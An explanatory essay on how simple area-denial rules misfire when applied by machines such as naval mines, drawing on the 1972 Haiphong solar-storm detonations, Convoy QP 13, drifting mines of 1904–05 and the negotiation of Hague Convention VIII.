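# How simple area-denial rules fail when machines apply them: naval mines, close-in weapons and exclusion zones

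## What happens to a rule when a machine has to apply it?

Area denial is the military practice of keeping others out of a place by making entry dangerous. At sea, navies lay mines across straits and harbour mouths and fit warships with automatic guns that fire at whatever flies in too close. Governments at war declare stretches of water closed and warn that ships or aircraft inside risk attack. All of these rely on a simple rule that whatever enters an area, or behaves in a certain way inside it, is a target.

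Machines applying simple area-denial rules have hit fishermen, neutral ships and the forces that set the rules, from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to the fighting in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. This can happen without any malfunction. A person can read a rule with its purpose in mind, but a machine can apply only what its sensors measure, and those measurements never exactly match what the rule's author meant it to cover.

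### From an order to a trigger rule

If an admiral orders the captain of a patrol ship to sink any enemy vessel that enters the bay, a competent captain needs little further explanation. Before an unattended weapon can carry out the same order, someone has to rewrite it, because sensors measure physical quantities rather than identifying enemies or vessels. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic and electromagnetic signals.

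"Enemy" is the hardest word to convert. It describes who commands a ship, a legal and political fact that no sensor can measure. A sensor can detect a ship's signature, the pattern of sound, heat, magnetism or radar reflection characteristic of its type, so the engineer compiles the signatures of the ships that the enemy sails. These signatures do not reliably identify an enemy, because shipyards export the same class of warship to several navies, and the same make of diesel engine may drive a patrol boat and a ferry. A hired freighter with an enemy crew also has the signature of a freighter.

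By "vessel", the admiral presumably meant a warship, but the obvious substitutes, size and speed, don't reliably identify one. A minimum length meant to leave out small craft could exclude missile boats, some of which are under forty metres long, and still include factory trawlers, some of which are more than a hundred. A fast ferry can outrun many frigates, and a warship looking for targets may move slowly.

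For a machine that tracks ships, "enters" means two position fixes, one outside the line and a later one inside it. Every fix has a margin of error, so a ship that passes close to the line can seem to cross it. The fixes also don't show intent. An admiral who talks of a ship entering a bay suggests that somebody aboard chose to come in, but a trawler with a dead engine that drifts in on the tide produces the same two fixes as a raider. Some weapons have no position fixes to use. For a mine on the seabed, "enters the bay" becomes "comes near this mine".

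The remaining term, "the bay", becomes a set of coordinates. If crossing that boundary switches a machine's permission to act on or off, the boundary is a geofence. The admiral may have cared about the bay only because transports were unloading there. If so, the reason for the order ends when the last transport sails, but the coordinates stay in force.

Without being told, the captain would know to stop when the war ended, to leave a hospital ship alone, to hold fire on a crew that had surrendered, and to radio the admiral about a case that made no sense. A machine will do none of this unless somebody expresses it as a sensor reading, a date or a place, and it is hard to say what sensor reading would indicate surrender.

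A rule that a machine can apply looks something like this: "Between these dates, if an object inside these coordinates gives a signature on this list and is longer than a set number of metres, fire." This is a trigger rule, a condition on sensor readings, place and time that makes a weapon fire without a further human decision. The part that describes the object is the target profile, the set of measurable features that stands for the thing the weapon is meant to attack. The ICRC also uses the term "target profile". Its example is a profile for a type of military vehicle, which might combine the vehicle's outline and its heat or radar signature with how fast and which way it is moving.

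How much harm the losses do depends partly on how crowded the water is. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, allows that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as high altitude or the open ocean, but argues that they cannot replace human judgement in close combat on land. A bay with a fishing port and a ferry terminal is more like a city street than the open ocean. A human captain can also make mistakes. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorised fire on the wrong place when radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all pointed to it. Two Rangers were wounded.

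### Detection, classification and identification

The bay order also conflates three tasks that require different evidence. Detection means determining whether anything is there, classification means determining what type of thing it is, such as a trawler or a frigate, and identification means determining whose it is. A radar that detects every hull in the bay can still be useless for identification, because it doesn't show who commands any of them.

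Land mines illustrate the gap between classifying a target and identifying whose it is. Sauer (2024), in *An Ethical Mine Field?*, describes an older German anti-tank mine that responds to pressure. It classifies targets by weight alone, so a heavy civilian truck could, in unlucky circumstances, set it off. Sauer then imagines a successor that would fire only at an object that matches a Russian T-72 tank in weight, appearance, sound and heat. This mine would classify targets far better, but it still couldn't distinguish a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one, because both countries field T-72s.

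Sensors usually reveal least about who a craft belongs to. Friendly forces can identify themselves through a coded radio exchange called IFF (identification friend or foe). A correct reply is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but silence is poor evidence that it is hostile, since neutral ships, civilian ships and friendly craft with broken equipment don't reply either. A rule that treats silence as hostile therefore covers many more craft than the enemy ones the admiral had in mind.

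### Two kinds of error

A trigger rule can fail in two ways. A false engagement is an attack on something the rule was not meant to hit. A missed threat is a real attacker that the rule fails to engage.

With the same sensors, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose the weapon in the bay fires at any vessel longer than thirty metres, and it sinks a forty-metre trawler. Raising the limit to sixty metres would protect the next such trawler but would also let in a forty-metre missile boat. No length limit can separate the two kinds of boat, because their lengths overlap, so the engineer would have to measure something else.

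The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US military policy on these weapons, openly accepts some risk of failure so that the weapons can still carry out their missions. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements, a term that covers false engagements and excessive collateral damage, to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The definition expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging anything. Someone then has to decide what level is acceptable. Sauer asks whether one false positive in a million would be safe enough for a mine with machine-learning software, or whether the standard should be one in ten million, and regards such questions as political as well as technical.

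A weapon can engage the wrong target even when its equipment works. According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor detects the right features accurately, the software or fuse responds properly, and the strike lands where it should. If the profile is wrong, the weapon can hit a ferry even when everything after the profile works perfectly.

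### The legal duties

The law of armed conflict places three basic duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require attackers to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians where feasible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. An enemy hospital ship meets every condition in the admiral's order, but the law still protects it from attack. The ICRC insists that these duties bind people, who can use machines for technical tasks but remain responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful.

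### When a person last decides

Mines, close-in weapons and exclusion zones differ in how long before the shot a person makes the last decision.

With a naval mine, the decision to attack comes when a crew lays and arms it, perhaps months before a ship sets it off. By then, both the shipping traffic and the war may have changed.

A close-in weapon is a short-range, largely automatic gun or missile system that defends a ship in the last seconds before impact. The decision to fire may come minutes earlier, when an operator switches on the automatic mode. The operator can still break off an engagement if there is time.

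An exclusion zone is an area that a warring state declares closed, warning that ships or aircraft inside risk attack. The declaration may be weeks old (and its legal effect is a separate question), but traditionally somebody on a ship or aircraft still assesses each contact and decides whether to fire, sometimes with only seconds to do so. If a navy loads the same zone into an armed drone as a geofence and lets the drone fire unaided, nobody assesses the contact before the drone fires. The last human decision is then the launch of the drone, or even the drawing of the zone's boundary.

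The time between a weapon's activation and its strike matters legally. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, though it acknowledges that others disagree. On this view, that person must judge in advance every strike that might follow, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays live, even though they do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike or when. That may be manageable for a gun that is live for ten minutes and fires only at incoming missiles, but for a mine that lies in a shipping lane all winter, it means forecasting everything that might sail past.

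Military practice partly reflects this difficulty. The ICRC reports that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where measures such as barriers keep civilians out, and that human operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. It identifies mines as the exception and calls their humanitarian consequences unacceptable.

### Is a mine an autonomous weapon?

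Under the US directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after somebody has activated it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) call this the most commonly cited definition but note that none is universally accepted.

The directive's glossary distinguishes selecting a target from naming a general class of targets. An operator who names a particular flotilla of enemy vessels has selected a target, and a weapon built to attack only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. "Any enemy vessel" is a general class, so a weapon that carried out the bay order unaided would be autonomous under the US definition, no matter how precisely the admiral had described the bay.

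The directive excludes mines, so its requirements for design, testing and approval do not apply to a naval mine, even though one may fit the wording of the definition. The directive covers close-in weapons, but they are exempt from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack.

All of this comes from the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) described in March as the most recent update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to issue a new one, so it was due in early September. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), a draft dated 3 November, still quotes the 2023 wording as the US definition. That is only weak evidence that the 2023 text is still in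 force, which remains uncertain.

There is disagreement over what a revised text should say. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the term to the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, even where a separate weapon does the shooting. On that view, a program that held the bay's coordinates and its list of signatures could itself be a weapon system. Lundgren and Wood report that a UN group of governmental experts has agreed a definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons. It largely follows the American one but adds the condition that the system can engage a target in a way that causes loss of life.

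People who call mines the first autonomous weapons rely on definitions under which a weapon is autonomous if it fires at something without further human intervention. These definitions don't require a computer, and mines met them long before computers existed. The ICRC likewise says the technology can be rudimentary and describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

Sauer and the ICRC disagree about what counts as selecting a target. For the ICRC, it is enough that a sensor reading triggers force according to a general profile. Sauer seems to require a test that can rule out some of the people or vehicles that reach the weapon. A tripwire landmine is either off or on, and in Sauer's view it "does not select targets" at all, because anyone who catches the wire sets it off. An anti-tank mine with sensors and a feedback mechanism does select, if crudely.

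Lundgren and Wood accept that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers even landmines, but they consider this a flaw. They argue that a category containing both landmines and missile-interception systems is too broad for most purposes, though it may be useful for setting basic norms about human control. Narrower definitions also have problems. A British definition from 2017, since superseded, reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood suspect a political motive, because such a strict standard made it easy for Britain to say it had no autonomous weapons.

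Sauer's distinction is about land mines, but it also separates two kinds of naval mine. Almost any hull that strikes a contact mine will set it off. An influence mine reacts to a ship's magnetic, acoustic or pressure effects without contact, and its designers can make it ignore some ships and explode near others. On Sauer's account, only the influence mine selects targets, so it can select the wrong ones.

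## How does a naval mine decide that a ship is a target?

A naval mine is an explosive charge that stays in the water until a passing vessel sets it off. A ship becomes a target by meeting the mine's trigger rule, which is often very simple. NATO's definition of a mine, quoted in Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), covers devices meant to damage or sink ships or to deter shipping from entering an area, without specifying whose ships.

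Since the 1770s, designers have repeatedly changed what mines measure. Most of these changes spared some vessels that an older mine would have hit.

### Contact mines

A contact mine explodes when something touches it. In the winter of 1777–78, the American inventor David Bushnell set kegs of gunpowder adrift on the Delaware River, hoping they would float down onto British ships at Philadelphia. The kegs would explode on touching anything. According to *Mine Warfare History and Technology* (Hartmann, 1975), none damaged a British ship, but one blew up a boat after the people in it handled the keg.

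Navies later moored contact mines to the seabed by cable, so that they floated at a set depth below the surface. Depth then became part of the target profile, because boats with shallow hulls, such as rowing boats and small fishing boats, pass over the mine. The mine still explodes against any ship whose hull reaches it, whatever the ship is doing there. The largest ship ever sunk by a mine, the *Britannic*, was serving as a British hospital ship in the First World War.

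Mines can also be laid deep enough to threaten submarines but let surface ships pass. In 1918 the US and British navies laid more than 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway to stop German submarines from reaching the Atlantic. The British laid deep mines at both ends of the barrier so that surface ships could pass above them, while the American mines in the middle reached almost to the surface and closed that stretch to all vessels. Hartmann notes that the deep sections were safe for surface traffic only if the mines stayed moored. He reports that 4 to 8 per cent of the mines exploded soon after the crews laid them, without a submarine setting them off.

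### Magnetic, acoustic and pressure mines

In 1939 Germany began laying mines that could detonate without a ship touching them. They lay on the seabed and reacted to the way a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. A wooden fishing boat with little steel in it could pass over safely, but a steel ferry or a neutral tanker could not.

A magnetic mine reacts to changes in the magnetic field it measures, and ships aren't the only cause of them. Hartmann describes a later type that its designers could not moor, because swaying in the Earth's field would have set it off.

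Acoustic mines react to underwater sound, mainly from engines and propellers. Germany first used them in the Thames Estuary in October 1940. They could be set to respond to any ship's propeller or only to a large ship's. A sailing boat or a ship with its engines stopped doesn't set off an acoustic mine, but a large wooden ship that a magnetic mine would miss can. A new kind of sensor may change which innocent ships are at risk without reducing the danger to them.

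A moving hull also changes the water pressure beneath it, and a pressure mine reacts to that change. Vessels that are at anchor or too small to change the pressure much do not set it off, but any large ship under way can. Hartmann notes that waves could also trigger the pressure sensor.

### Combined signals, ship counters and torpedoes

To keep waves from setting off pressure mines, American designers in the Second World War combined pressure and magnetic sensors, so that a mine exploded only if both registered a ship. A wave changes the pressure but not the magnetic field, so it no longer set off the mine.

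Combining signals works well for screening out things that aren't ships, but much less well for screening out ships that aren't enemies. A steel passenger liner changes the magnetic field, makes noise and alters the water pressure at the same time, so it can meet every condition that a warship of similar size would.

Hartmann wrote in 1975 that mines could already "compute the difference between a target, a fake, and the background". Later mines can compare a sound with stored recordings, down to the noise of a particular design of propeller. A navy can therefore set a mine to react only to certain types of ship, or to ignore types in its own fleet. Limiting the targets protects many civilian ships, provided that they don't sound like one of the target types. It also depends on having up-to-date recordings of the right ships.

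Some mines count ships. They let a set number pass and explode under the next one, which saves the mine for the traffic that follows a minesweeper. The counter doesn't distinguish military ships from neutral ones. If nine in ten of the ships using a channel are neutral merchant ships, arriving in no particular order, the fourth ship to pass is as likely to be neutral as the first. If minesweepers usually go first, the counter may make the mine more likely to hit a neutral ship, because it lets through the ships that are most certain to be military.

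The largest improvement for civilian shipping came from mines that attack only submarines. The Mark 60 CAPTOR, which the US Navy used from 1979 to 2001, released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine-like sound. Surface ships, including almost all civilian traffic, don't match that target profile, and navies own nearly all submarines. The remaining risk is mostly to neutral and friendly submarines, which can resemble an enemy's. Because the torpedo travels, it can endanger them even when they are some distance from the mine.

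### What no sensor on a mine can measure

Everything a mine can measure comes from a ship's body and motion, so a freighter sounds the same the day after it is sold to a foreign company. More sensors therefore help a mine classify a ship but not identify whose it is, unless only one navy in the area uses ships of that type.

A heavy cargo pushes the hull deeper and may affect the pressure reading, but a mine cannot distinguish a thousand tonnes of shells from a thousand tonnes of wheat. It also cannot measure intent, since a ship that turns towards a port could be bringing in troops or looking for shelter from a storm.

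How much these limits matter depends on which ships the minelayer wants to stop. In 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 magnetic, acoustic and pressure mines around Japan. Hartmann estimates that 670 ships were sunk or severely damaged in the last four and a half months of the war, of which 65 were warships. If the order had been to sink only warships, about nine in ten of these would have been false engagements. But the campaign was meant to stop all of Japan's shipping, including imports of oil, raw materials and food, so the mines were hitting the planners' intended targets. Whether such a plan is lawful is a separate matter. The same sensors would do far worse in a strait full of neutral ships.

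The Chatham House summary of a workshop of legal experts says that navies should program mines that can distinguish between vessels to attack only legitimate objectives, and that such mines therefore don't need to become inactive if they break loose. This is fairly persuasive for a mine that reacts only to submarines, but much less so for one that reacts to large merchant ships. Whether a merchant ship is a lawful target can depend on what it carries and for whom, and the mine has no information about either.

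### The solar storm of August 1972

In May 1972 the United States began mining North Vietnam's ports to cut off supplies arriving by sea. According to Greer's *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor* (1997), part of the attraction was that a minefield would not need warships to enforce it. A blockade by warships would have meant repeated confrontations with foreign ships, and officials remembered facing Soviet ships during the Cuban missile crisis. Using mines avoided such confrontations, but it also meant that no American crew would be there to check what was setting the mines off. By the end of the year, US forces had laid more than 8,000 mines in coastal waters and 3,000 in rivers and inland waterways, according to Seapower's *Latent Lethality*.

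On 4 August, the crew of a US aircraft near a minefield off Hon La saw 20 to 25 explosions in about thirty seconds. They also saw 25 to 30 patches of mud in the water, which may have been traces of other blasts (Carter 2018, *Massive Solar Eruptions 'Probably' Detonated Dozens of US Sea Mines in Vietnam War*). No ship that could have caused the explosions was in sight, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Did a Huge Solar Storm Detonate Deep Sea Mines During the Vietnam War?* The mines had self-destruct timers, but the earliest had another thirty days to run.

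Within two weeks the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, Admiral Bernard Clarey, asked whether the sun could be responsible. Early August had brought some of the most intense solar activity on record. One eruption threw out a cloud of magnetised gas that reached the Earth in 14.6 hours, instead of the usual two or three days, and disturbed the Earth's magnetic field. Many of the mines reacted to magnetic changes. After consulting space scientists in Colorado, the Navy concluded with "a high degree of probability" that the solar storm had set off the mines.

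Space scientists largely overlooked the episode until 2018, when Delores Knipp of the University of Colorado Boulder and three colleagues reconstructed it in the journal *Space Weather*. *Powerful solar storm likely detonated mines during Vietnam War* (Griffin, 2018), an account from the journal's publisher, reports that Navy personnel in aircraft saw dozens of mines explode, but that according to Knipp, the Navy concluded the storm had probably caused more than 4,000 detonations.

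These numbers are compatible. One crew saw the two dozen or so explosions over one minefield in half a minute, whereas the 4,000 appears to be the Navy's total for all its minefields off North Vietnam, most of which that crew could not have seen. That total equals more than a third of the mines US forces laid in the campaign. Griffin doesn't explain how the Navy arrived at it, so it is best treated as an estimate. CU Boulder's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018) describes the naval report more cautiously, as covering "dozens, and maybe more".

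Even at the lower number, the problem with the rule is clear. The mines tested for a change in the magnetic field, and the field did change. Their designers had treated such a change as a ship because, in that place and on an ordinary day, a ship was the most likely cause. The rule could therefore fail even when every part of the mine worked. It also wasn't obvious in advance which storms would be dangerous. Carter notes that this storm was far weaker than one in 2003 on the usual index of magnetic disturbance.

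The storm also weakened the minefields. A mine can explode only once, so each one that went off with no ship nearby left a gap that a supply ship could have used. With most trigger rules, designers can reduce missed threats by accepting more false engagements, or the reverse, but here each false engagement also made a missed threat more likely.

According to Scientific American's *A Solar Storm Detonated U.S. Navy Mines During the Vietnam War*, the Navy responded to the detonations by quickly researching mines that would better resist solar effects. A mine that also had to detect propeller noise before exploding would probably have survived the storm, because solar storms don't produce that noise, but it would still have exploded under a neutral freighter.

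### When the mine moves

A moored mine's trigger rule is limited to one place only because the mooring holds the mine there. If the cable breaks, the mine drifts, and the same rule applies wherever it goes. The chart still shows danger at the old position, where there may no longer be any, and shows open water where the mine is now.

Some navies have deliberately set mines adrift. Chatham House considers drifting mines the type most likely to damage unintended targets, including the ships of the state that laid them, because that state typically cannot control them once they are in the water. A 1907 convention requires unanchored mines to become harmless within an hour. Moored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, but the mechanism for disabling them may fail after years in seawater.

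In the first month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, military divers from Turkey and Romania had to deal with stray mines near their own coasts, though neither country was a party to the war. Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift on purpose, but a drifting mine posed much the same danger to ships in the western Black Sea whether someone had released it or a storm had torn it loose.

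### Convoy QP 13

Supporters of mining can reply that a declared minefield doesn't need to identify anyone, because any ship that stays out is safe. Hartmann quotes the naval historian Arnold Lott, who called mine warfare humanitarian partly because enemy ships enter a minefield "by their own choice". This argument is reasonable when captains know where the minefield is and where they are. In July 1942, an Allied convoy sailed into a British minefield off Iceland because its captains lacked that knowledge.

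Convoy QP 13 was returning from the Soviet ports of Arkhangelsk and Murmansk with 35 merchant ships, most of them empty, when the British Admiralty ordered it to split. Nineteen ships went to Scotland, and sixteen, mainly American, continued around the north-west of Iceland. J. Hiss, the captain of one of the merchant ships, became commodore of this second group. A month earlier, the British had laid a minefield at the entrance to the Denmark Strait, close to the new route. Nobody had briefed Hiss about it, because the diversion hadn't been planned when the convoy sailed.

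The escort commander, A. J. Cubison, knew about the minefield. On the evening of 5 July he suggested that the ships form two columns so that they could pass between the mines and the coast. But there was fog and a gale, and the sky had been overcast for so long that the last reliable position was 72 hours old. Cubison had to estimate the convoy's position from the depth of the water.

At about ten o'clock, lookouts on his ship, the minesweeper HMS *Niger*, mistook an iceberg about a mile ahead for Iceland's North Cape. The *Niger* turned west to avoid it and struck a mine forty minutes later.

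Cubison signalled a turn back to the south-west before he died, but ships behind him were already setting off mines. Some merchant crews thought they were under attack by submarines or a surface raider. Four merchant ships sank and two more were damaged so badly that their owners later wrote them off. The disaster killed 173 people, including 119 of the 127 aboard the *Niger*. Twenty-six of the dead had survived the sinking of another ship in an earlier convoy. The *Roselys*, a Free French escort, spent more than six hours searching the minefield and rescued 179 men.

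This was fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The mines had no means of recognising an Allied ship, so Allied ships relied on charts, briefings and navigation for protection, and the mistake was there rather than in the mines. The British admiral commanding in Iceland blamed the late change of plan and the lack of any agreement about what to do if land didn't appear when expected. The escorts' radar was also unreliable, and no radio beacon marked the way through the gap. A human gunner on the scene might have had a last chance to recognise the convoy, though a poor one in that fog.

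### Timers and remote control

Designers can limit how long a mine's trigger rule applies. An arming delay keeps the mine inactive for a period after laying. At Haiphong the delay was three days, which, together with a public warning, was meant to give foreign ships time to leave. A self-neutralising timer makes the mine inert after a set period. Greer reports that the timers on the Haiphong mines could be set for a few months.

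Neither kind of timer makes the mine better at distinguishing enemy ships from neutral ones. If nine in ten of the ships in a channel are neutral and a mine reacts to all of them equally, there is a nine in ten chance that the first ship it hits will be neutral, whether the mine is live for a week or a year. A shorter life reduces the risk to neutral and enemy ships alike.

An arming delay can help indirectly by giving neutral ships time to leave. If most of them do, enemy ships make up a larger share of the remaining traffic, even though the trigger rule is the same. But this depends on whether crews choose to leave. At Haiphong, shipping stopped as soon as the mines were laid, before any were armed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* counts 27 merchant ships from the Soviet and Chinese bloc that stayed in port for the rest of 1972 rather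 than risk the passage.

Timers also fail. Many of the mines dropped around Japan in 1945 were supposed to become inert by themselves, but the mechanism didn't always work, and clearing them took years. After the Vietnam War, the United States agreed in January 1973 to neutralise the mines it had laid, even though they had timers.

Remote control lets a navy suspend the rule or end it early. Chatham House describes mines that can be switched off and on by a coded acoustic signal. A navy could use this to open a channel for a relief ship or shut down a minefield after a ceasefire. But while the mine is on, it applies the same test as before. In peacetime, the United States does not regard controlled mines as a hazard to navigation and sees no duty to announce them in international waters. Some other states hold that nobody may lay such mines there.

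An older form of remote control does affect how accurately mines are used against the right ships. From the American Civil War onwards, some harbour defences used mines that an operator on shore could detonate electrically. Commanders preferred these to contact mines because friendly ships could pass over them safely. The operator could look at a ship before deciding whether to fire, but somebody had to keep watch whenever ships might come, and fog could hide the ships from view.

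## Why did fishermen's deaths lead to the first rules for automatic weapons at sea?

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines in the waters off Manchuria. Hundreds broke loose or had never been moored, and drifted out to sea. Higgins (1909) writes in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences* that they went on killing people from neutral countries long after the war ended. Many of the dead were fishermen from China, which had stayed neutral.

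In the summer of 1907, 44 states sent delegates to the Second Peace Conference at The Hague, where Britain proposed restrictions on mines. China supported them with a statement that Higgins quotes. According to the statement, the Chinese government still had to equip coastal boats with special gear to raise and destroy floating mines, which were found in China's own waters and on the open sea. Even so, a "very considerable number" of coasting vessels, fishing boats, junks and sampans had sunk with all hands. China put the deaths at five to six hundred. Hull (1908), in *The Two Hague Conferences*, gives the same figure, but a cable dated 4 July in the New Zealand newspaper the Press (*The Peace Conference*, 1907) mentions only "hundreds" of fishermen and sailors.

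The figure is an estimate, and the statement doesn't explain how officials reached it. If a boat sinks and everyone aboard dies, no one is left to report whether a mine or a storm sank it, and the government may never have learned of some losses.

Captain Ottley of the Royal Navy told the delegates that few ships used the China Seas, and that the same mines near the Baltic, the Dardanelles, Gibraltar or Dover would have caused a series of catastrophes that the whole civilised world would have noticed. This was probably a good way to persuade Europeans, though it implied that several hundred Chinese deaths had not been enough to persuade them.

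### The bargaining over where mines could go

Britain's draft would have banned all unanchored mines, and moored mines that stayed live after breaking loose. It would also have banned using mines to blockade trade, and limited minelaying to the warring states' territorial waters, or up to ten miles off fortified naval ports.

The draft did not restrict mines that an operator on shore fires through an electric cable. Ottley said nobody could object to those, and Higgins calls them harmless to peaceful shipping. The word "automatic" in the eventual treaty's title reflects this exception, since the rules were for mines that explode without anyone deciding to fire at a particular ship.

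Britain also had the world's largest navy, and other states had reasons to want a cheap weapon that could threaten it. Italy's naval delegate pointed out that mines gave weak navies an inexpensive defence, and that a ship fleeing a stronger one might save itself by dropping them in its wake. Germany wanted to allow mines throughout the "theatre of war", which it defined to include any stretch of sea where fighting was possible because both sides' forces were approaching. This definition could have covered most of the North Sea.

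A limit on where moored mines could be laid won a vote by 15 to 11, but ten delegations abstained and eight were absent. After a long argument about whether such a small majority should count, the committee had the treaty redrafted to keep only what more than half of the delegations had supported, which removed the limit.

Colombia then proposed allowing states to use moored mines only to defend their own coasts, within range of their guns. Its delegate, Santiago Pérez Triana, deplored the killing of brave sailors by "a murderous agent laid by an absent enemy". The amendment failed for the same reason, with sixteen states voting for it and fifteen against.

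### The convention as a specification

The delegates signed Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907. Its first seven articles contain nearly all its substance (official British text in His Majesty's Stationery Office, *International Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, 1910). Some of these articles specify how mines must be built, while others depend on what naval officers intend or what governments find convenient.

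Article 1 is the most useful to an engineer. It requires an unanchored mine to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed, because a live torpedo that has missed is in effect a drifting mine.

The first requirement limits how long the trigger rule applies, and the second limits where, so the mooring works roughly like a geofence. Neither changes which objects set off the mine. Both requirements are also easy to test. An inspector can cut a cable and see whether the mine disarms itself, without having to decide which ships it should hit.

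Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". This depends on why someone laid the mines, which no inspector can test. The German delegate objected that the clause was subjective. Sir Ernest Satow, for Britain, replied that a plain ban on mining commercial ports would have avoided the problem. Higgins considers the clause futile, since a government need only claim another purpose, and almost any port that can take a freighter can also take a warship. France and Germany nevertheless entered reservations rejecting it.

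The US Navy's current legal handbook still uses this wording. *An Act of War?* (Truver, 2014) summarises the handbook as prohibiting laying mines off enemy ports with the sole objective of intercepting commercial shipping, but allowing them in a "strategic blockade" of the same ports.

Article 3 requires "every possible precaution" for the security of peaceful shipping when a state uses moored mines. States at war must also do their utmost to make these mines harmless after a limited time, but the article doesn't specify how long. The self-neutralising timers already described serve this purpose. If nobody is watching the mines anymore, the state must announce the danger zones "as soon as military exigencies permit". Article 4 is stricter with neutral states, which must give notice in advance if they mine their own coasts.

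A notice leaves the mine as indiscriminate as before and relies on captains to keep their ships away. That can work for a shipping line with an office that reads official notices. But a warning sent to mariners and through diplomatic channels probably would not have reached the crew of a sampan, and it would have given the wrong location once the mines had drifted.

The same conference debated whether a navy could bombard an otherwise undefended port because it had mines off its harbour. Hull reports that most delegations thought not, because they saw a mine as a passive instrument that harmed an enemy only if the enemy approached it. This is a fair description of a moored mine in a declared minefield, but the mines that killed the Chinese fishermen had drifted to them.

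Article 5 requires each state to do its utmost to remove its own mines when the war ends. For moored mines off the enemy's coast, the minelayer instead gives the enemy their positions, and the enemy clears them. The minelayer therefore has to keep records, though these would have been of little help to a neutral like China with mines that had already drifted.

Article 6 weakens much of this. States that did not yet own mines meeting the requirements of Articles 1 and 3 promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Satow proposed deadlines of one year for unanchored mines and three for moored ones. Seventeen delegations voted in favour and nine against, but seventeen was again short of a majority of the conference. Higgins concludes that, without a deadline, Article 6 in effect nullifies the prohibitions in Article 1.

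Under Article 7, the convention applies in a war only if every state fighting in it is a party. Russia, which had laid some of the mines that drifted into Chinese waters, did not sign, and neither did China.

### What the treaty left out

The convention does not require mines to distinguish warships from trawlers. No contact mine could do so, so this requirement would have banned contact mines, and according to the convention's preamble, a ban was not yet possible.

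A ban limited to the high seas had more support among lawyers. The Institut de Droit international, a private association of international lawyers, had already endorsed one at Ghent in 1906. It upheld the ban in Paris in 1910, after the Peace Conference had declined to adopt it.

When the conference adopted the convention on 9 October, Satow objected that it did not restrict where a state at war could lay moored mines. He argued that the right of neutrals to sail the high seas safely should come before the "transitory right" of states to fight there. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein replied for Germany that rules which navies could not follow in an emergency would bring the law into disrepute. He thought the surest guides for sailors were conscience, good sense and a sense of duty to humanity.

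Marschall had a point about unworkable rules, but conscience can restrain sailors only while they are deciding whether and where to lay mines. When a fishing boat hits a mine six months later, no sailor is there to reconsider.

The treaty also covers only contact mines, so its wording became outdated when influence mines arrived. Lawyers disagree about how far the rules extend. In *Beyond Hague VIII* (2014), Letts says that on a strict reading they don't apply to other types. Truver says they would apply to influence mines too. *Naval mines* (2017), also by Letts, cites the scholar Steven Haines, who accepts the rules as customary law only for contact mines, where they bind even states that never joined the treaty.

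The old text is hard to apply to newer mines. An influence mine resting on the seabed has no mooring, so a literal reader of Article 1 might call it unanchored and apply the one-hour limit. The US handbook avoids this by applying that limit only to unanchored mines that are not "affixed or embedded on the bottom". As a result, the article's most testable requirements have no effect on mines that rest on the seabed.

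### How the rules fared in war

Russia entered the First World War in 1914 without having joined the convention, so under Article 7 the treaty did not formally bind any of the states at war. The treaty had entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's copy of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Its first term was seven years, and the parties had promised to reopen the question of mines six months before that term ended. That put the review in the summer of 1916, when many of them were at war with one another. The convention stayed in force because it continued automatically after the first term unless a state withdrew.

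In 1918 Britain and the United States laid the mine barrier between Scotland and Norway, much of it on the high seas. Even if the convention had applied, it would not have forbidden this, because Britain had failed to get the area limits it wanted in 1907. Satow had warned that year that the convention would leave states free to mine the high seas.

The American mining of Japan in 1945 shows how little Article 2 restrains a campaign against shipping. The campaign used influence mines, which the article did not cover on a strict reading. Even if they had been contact mines, the planners could have pointed to the warships they hit and the military cargoes aboard merchant ships to argue that stopping trade, though a central aim, was not the sole one.

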